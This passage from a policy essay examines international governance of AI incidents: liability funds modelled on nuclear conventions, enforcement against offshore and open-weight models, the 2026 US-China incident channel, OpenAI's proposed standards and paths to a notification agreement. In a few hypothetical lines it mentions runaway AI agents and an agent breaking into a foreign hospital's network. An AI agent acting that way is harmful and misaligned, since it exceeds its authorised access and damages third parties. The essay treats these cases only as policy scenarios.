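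But the United States used it for its own security, and foreigners had no part in the decision. A hospital in Canada or India that relied on Fable 5 lost it without warning, and nobody there could appeal or ask for an exception. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans could have kept the model while everyone else lost it.

Other governments noticed their dependence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) describes similar debates in India and Europe. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, especially open models. No government can switch off an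 open model. Each time Washington uses its power without consulting anyone, it gives other countries more reason to choose models beyond its reach, which will make that power less useful in a real emergency.

### Liability and compensation funds

Moving abroad is less attractive if victims can claim the same money wherever the company goes.

The Paris Convention on nuclear liability, which is separate from the shipping agreement, offers a model. Victims claim from the plant's operator and don't have to prove that it was careless. Tran describes three layers of money, each used when the previous one runs out: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is, and €300 million from the member states together. Claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, so neither side can shop for a more favorable court.

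Deciding who should pay is much harder for AI harms than for nuclear accidents. A nuclear plant has one operator, usually a large one, while the dosage app has a developer, an app firm and a data-centre company. If the law sends all claims to the app firm, the victims may bankrupt it and still get little. If it sends them to the developer, the developer may pay for mistakes the app firm made and could have prevented. Tran notes that Germany and Austria made a similar objection to the nuclear rule, which can let a careless supplier escape liability.

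Membership also affects who can claim compensation. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna Conventions were not linked, so a victim in a country under one convention could not necessarily claim for an accident under the other. An AI fund that covered only residents of its member countries could likewise leave out the families in country D.

A fund can also pay victims without deciding who was at fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes did this for people injured by vaccines, including in places without working courts. Tran doubts that taxpayers should finance a similar fund for AI, because companies would keep the profits while the public covered the losses, and governments might compete to regulate less. A levy on large developers would avoid most of that problem. The fund's managers would still have to decide whether a chatbot caused an injury and how long after the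 event people can claim. Under the Paris Convention, the limit is generally ten years for damage to property and, in many member states, 30 years for personal injury.

### Which mechanism works against whom?

| Mechanism | Large laboratory with worldwide sales | Small offshore service | Open-weight model already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties tied to market access | Strong, except for internal models | Weak; it can leave or ignore the law | Can bind the developer, but not the copies |
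| Duties on the whole developer | Strong, including for internal models | None; it spends too little | Can require tests before the next release |
| Minimum standards with mutual recognition | Useful, if the minimum is not too low | Helps honest firms; others ignore it | Very little |
| Pressure on lenient states | Rarely needed | Some; it may close one base until the service finds another | Very little, since copies can be anywhere |
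| Control through suppliers | Strong, through chips and cloud computing | The best available, though often temporary | Can remove public copies, but not private ones |
| Order from the home government | Very strong, if that government is willing | Depends on whether it has a willing home government | None |
| Liability and compensation funds | Strong; it has money to pay | Liability is weak, but a fund can pay victims | Liability is uncertain, but a fund can pay victims |

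Almost all useful controls on open-weight models have to be applied before release, so a government that wants to control these models needs to impose duties on developers during training and testing. It can do this only for developers within its reach. A country like Canada that adopts a Chinese open model therefore depends on checks made in China, though it can also test the model itself before hospitals or ministries start to use it.

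### Objections

The French AI and Digital Council argues that large technology companies use claims of danger to stifle competitors and keep advanced AI in a few hands. The suspicion is reasonable, because if Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google write the scale for rating security flaws, smaller companies will probably have to follow it. But the argument applies less to a duty that starts at $1 billion of annual spending, since only the incumbents would have to comply. Small firms should still have to obey basic prohibitions, such as the ban on making sexual images of children, because some of the worst services are tiny. They could do so without writing the long safety documents that a large laboratory can easily produce.

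Measures against lenient states can harm poorer countries. The Institute for Security Studies warns that African states whose flags the shadow fleet uses may face more inspections, insurance restrictions and diplomatic pressure, all of which hurt their legitimate trade. Some of these states never offered their flags. Eswatini, for example, has no ship registry, yet several ships have claimed to be registered there. A list of states that are lenient on AI would need to distinguish governments that refuse to help from those that lack staff or whose names a company has used without permission.

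Other systems have found ways to reduce the harm. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and it gave the poorest countries more time to improve. The Tokyo MOU trains inspectors, and in 2025 it used money from a Japanese foundation to send experts to Fiji, Peru, the Philippines, Vanuatu and Vietnam. Similar help would also make an AI incident response system work better, because a country must be able to investigate a harmful service before it can stop it.

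The objection about values is the hardest to answer. Governments ordinarily decide what companies may offer their own residents. But a country that demands that a company remove something worldwide decides for everyone, and a government that can do this to a dangerous model can also do it to political speech it dislikes. Port inspectors largely avoid this problem by enforcing international conventions rather than their own country's rules. AI has no such conventions yet, so worldwide demands should be limited to a few things that almost every country forbids, such as sexual images of children or help with chemical weapons. Countries could deal with everything else through local rules. The people harmed by this limit would include adults whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes, because a service could keep making the images legally in one country and showing them to the whole world.

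## Which governments and companies would join, and on what terms?

Governments have so far been more willing to exchange information about AI incidents than to accept binding duties. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other, but nothing they have published requires them to use it. OpenAI wants common international standards for reporting incidents, but it wants each government to be free to decide whether to adopt them.

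### What the United States and China agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), but they signed nothing on AI there (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). The first session of the new talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

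On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. His reason was that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). The proposal left out US controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which probably made it easier for both sides to accept.

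The two governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their statements match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and China's State Council of "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The difference may only be one of vocabulary, but if American officials take SI to mean only the most advanced models, the dosage app's mistakes could count as an incident in China and not in the United States.

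EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two months later, neither government had still said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

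Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese state news agency's account does not mention the incident channel (Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not require either side to tell the other when something goes wrong.

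The channel also depends on wider relations between the United States and China. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two leaders expect to meet in Miami before then, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Because the channel grew out of trade talks, either government could use it as leverage in them. Tension could also close the channel when it is most useful. In 2022, China suspended several military talks with the United States after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

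### Information or obligations?

Several governments require companies to report to them about AI, but none of the main players has clearly made a binding promise to warn other governments.

| Party | Exchanging incident information | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| US administration | Proposed and agreed a channel with China | Opposes global regulation of AI |
| China | Agreed to the same channel | Calls for shared rules, but is unlikely to accept outside inspection |
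| EU | Allows officials to share reports abroad under a confidentiality arrangement | Binds companies, but does not oblige officials to warn other countries |
| Australia | Seeks common international reporting standards | Plans a national reporting duty for companies |
| India and Canada | Have AI safety institutes that could exchange information | Unclear |
| United Nations | Offers a scientific panel and a forum for discussion | Generally cannot override its members on technology |

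At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts this position with the administration's private negotiations with China. The two are compatible if the administration sees a hotline as diplomacy and a reporting duty as regulation. In that case, it might join a system for exchanging warnings as long as the system isn't described as a regulator.

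The outgoing Congress gives little indication of how the one taking office in January 2027 will treat incident reporting, but in November lawmakers in both parties were pushing for tougher policy on China. One senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. A president can open a hotline without Congress, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so domestic politics also favours a hotline.

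Xi sounds keener on international rules than Trump does. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. But Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. China could therefore support common rules but refuse the checks that would show whether anyone follows them.

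The EU has gone furthest in binding companies, though Chatham House says it has lately been moving from safety towards "competitiveness", which is consistent with the postponement of its high-risk rules. Middle powers want a say in what happens when a foreign model causes harm. Australia learned the need for this from the Medicare breach, and Canada from losing access to Anthropic's models in June. But middle powers also depend on American or Chinese developers for technology, and Chatham House thinks this has made them less inclined to pursue strict rules. India might gain more than most from shared warnings because its people use foreign models in so many languages, but it would be negotiating with the countries that supply those models.

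AI incidents received a great deal of attention at the UN meetings of September 2026. Albanese announced the Medicare breach in the General Assembly on 23 September, and Sam Altman was due to brief the Security Council the same day. Neither the speech nor the briefing commits any country to reporting future incidents.

### OpenAI's plan for common standards

On 21 September, OpenAI proposed that the United States lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, including AI that increasingly develops its own successors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would run the work with national industry bodies, building on the network of AI safety institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea and Singapore.

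The standards would cover how to measure the share of a company's research done by AI, when a person must immediately review automated research, and how to classify, track and report incidents. Common severity levels would be useful. Gomez and colleagues had trouble scoring Grok's images consistently even within one team, and officials in twenty countries would be less consistent without an agreed scale.

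OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Governments would decide whether to put them into law, so a company could have a detailed method for grading model thefts and still have no duty to report one. OpenAI compared the plan to aviation, where countries share technical standards but keep their authority. In aviation, though, states have also accepted a duty to notify each other of accidents.

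OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack as a preview of the risks. It published the plan eleven days after it emailed Services Australia and two days before the public heard about the Medicare breach. A company that expects criticism for late reporting has an interest in helping to write the reporting rules, though that does not make the plan a bad one.

The plan lists no Chinese institute. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Washington was exploring a hotline with Beijing at the same time. Each effort may depend on the other, because Chinese developers have little reason to follow a standard that an American agency controls, and people worldwide run Chinese open-weight models.

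### What other companies want

Other laboratories have taken positions on parts of the problem. Anthropic supported SB 53 and, after the government made it withdraw two models, asked for a transparent legal process for such orders. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several large developers, wants near misses reported through voluntary channels. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

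A single standard would save a large developer from having to work out, while still containing an incident, which definitions and deadlines applied. But each company gains most if the standard resembles what it already does. OpenAI and Google mostly run models on servers they control, so a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a faulty model would be expensive but feasible for them, but a developer that releases open weights could not comply with it. Small firms that build apps would probably benefit most from a simple form, but they are the least likely to have anyone at the negotiations.

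### Reasons to stay out

Secrecy is the most serious reason for governments to hold back. A report that an unreleased model broke into a well-defended network reveals what the model can do, and may also reveal which defences failed. If the flaw has not been fixed, the recipient could exploit it. This worry is reasonable. In July, Chow reported, former American officials recommended talks with China partly because the United States would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this could conclude that they should say as little as possible. Companies face a milder version of the problem, because an honest account of a training failure may show competitors how they train their models.

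Reports can also harm whoever sends them. South Africa lost flights and tourists after it reported Omicron, and a government that admits an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network would give Beijing a reason for sanctions. Limits on how recipients may use a report help between friendly countries with independent courts, but nobody could enforce them between rivals.

Those who report incidents honestly can look worse than those who are dishonest or careless. Suppose the laboratories in each of two countries have a total of 20 serious incidents a year, but the first country's laboratories detect and report 18 and the second's only six. The first country then appears three times as dangerous because its monitoring is better, and its politicians may question the decision to join.

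Distrust of a rival's data is even harder to overcome. Suppose American agents get into Chinese government computers ten times, eight times by accident and twice as deliberate attacks. If Washington reports all the accidents and passes off one of the attacks as an accident, eight of its nine notices are true. If it disguises both attacks, eight of its ten notices are true. Beijing would have assumed the same proportion of accidents without any notices, so it learns nothing from them about intent. A notice is more believable if it includes details the recipient can check, such as times and server addresses, but those are the details the sender wants to keep secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That is sensible, though it may leave out the details the recipient needs to tell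 whether an intrusion was an attack.

Some people oppose common rules on principle, because countries that regulate differently can learn from each other. Nobody knows yet whether 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days is the best deadline for reporting an AI incident. Earlier reports are more useful but contain more errors. If countries tried different deadlines, officials could compare the results after a few years. Once everyone has adopted the same rule, a mistake in it is hard to see and even harder to correct. Officials might have learned from New York's original law whether early reports of stolen model weights are worth having, but the state switched to California's narrower definition before the law took effect.

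I find no good answer to this argument as it applies to uniform legal duties, beyond keeping them few.

It is a much weaker argument against a shared contact list or a common form, and countries can compare their experiments only if they record incidents in similar ways.

### Could a crisis break the deadlock?

Chatham House argues that international AI governance has failed because of governments' incentives, not a lack of foresight about the risks. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no reason to let a treaty constrain them. China will not open its models to inspectors, and poorer countries put access to technology first. Better summits cannot change these incentives, but a crisis might. When the damage is visible and time is short, governments find it harder to block an agreement and start to see cooperation as a solution instead of a burden.

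Crises usually produce rules of some kind, and people who have prepared are better placed to shape them. The paper's examples include the nuclear conventions adopted after Chernobyl and the Financial Stability Board, which governments created after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The paper does not claim that crises are desirable or that they reliably produce good rules.

Chatham House wants governments to draft modular agreements now, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so they can sign them quickly later. Under its plan, AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies and funding for it. Governments would decide in advance what triggers their emergency powers, subject to democratic control, and diplomats and technical experts would build back-channels before they need them. Companies would develop ways to shut down or patch models, and officials would prepare to explain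 a crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

The incidents of 2026 give this argument only modest support. The American and Chinese leaders had agreed to talk in May, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain why the talks began, though it may have helped turn them towards incidents. Australia's response was quick and fairly ambitious but almost entirely domestic. Governments adopted a convention on early notification within five months of Chernobyl, but almost five months after the Hugging Face attack they had a bilateral channel with no public threshold.

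Chatham House could fairly reply that nobody died in the OpenAI incidents and that they were too mild to count as a crisis. But this makes the theory hard to test, since any failure to agree can be explained by saying the crisis was not bad enough. A severe crisis could also drive governments apart. The American emergency order of June 2026 cut off allies without consulting them. If a Chinese model disabled American hospitals, Congress might demand retaliation well before anyone considered a treaty.

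The practical advice survives these doubts. Drafting an agreement and naming contacts costs little, and both would be useful in a small incident too.

### Three paths to membership

Governments could start with a small group of countries and add more, ask every country to accept one light obligation, or set up hotlines between pairs of countries.

| Path | Main advantage | Main weakness | In the Medicare case |
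|---|---|---|---|
| Small group that grows | Members can share details and practise together | Leaves out China at first, and perhaps many countries where harm occurs | Could have warned Australia, if OpenAI had told the US government |
| Universal duty to notify | Covers countries that no group would invite early | Slow to negotiate, with no penalty for silence | The same, and only if the duty covered this kind of breach |
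| Bilateral hotlines | Quick to set up, even between rivals | Other countries hear nothing | A US–China line would not have helped Australia |

The group could start small, with the United States and the ten countries on OpenAI's list. It would cover users on five continents and the country where most frontier developers are based. New members could join once they had shown they answer messages at night and protect confidential details. The group would depend heavily on the US government's willingness to share bad news about American companies. Without the United States, the other ten could still compare reports of harm, but they would lack most of the developers' records.

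A universal duty could be very short: a government that learns that an AI system developed or run on its territory has seriously harmed people in another country, or broken into computers there, must tell that country within a day. This would not regulate how anyone builds AI, so it comes closer than most proposals to meeting Trump's objection. It could also take effect before every country joins, as the nuclear notification convention did with three. But a government can only pass on what it knows, so the duty would not have helped Australia in August unless OpenAI also had to report the Medicare breach to the US government.

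Hotlines suit countries that fear each other. A message through one could stop a government from treating a runaway agent as an act of war, which matters more between the United States and China than between Australia and Canada. They are a poor basis for a wider system because the number of links grows much faster than the number of countries. If every pair among *n* countries has its own line, they need

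n(n − 1) / 2

lines. Eleven countries would need 55, and the UN's 193 members would need 18,528. With a shared contact list, each country only has to maintain one entry.

The paths can be combined. The most promising approach is probably to start the small group now, let any country accept its duty to notify without joining the rest of the agreement, and keep the US–China line separate. China could then warn Kenya about a faulty model without giving its technical records to an American-led group. If the small group instead requires full membership to send or receive warnings, the countries least able to detect AI harm will be the last to learn of it.
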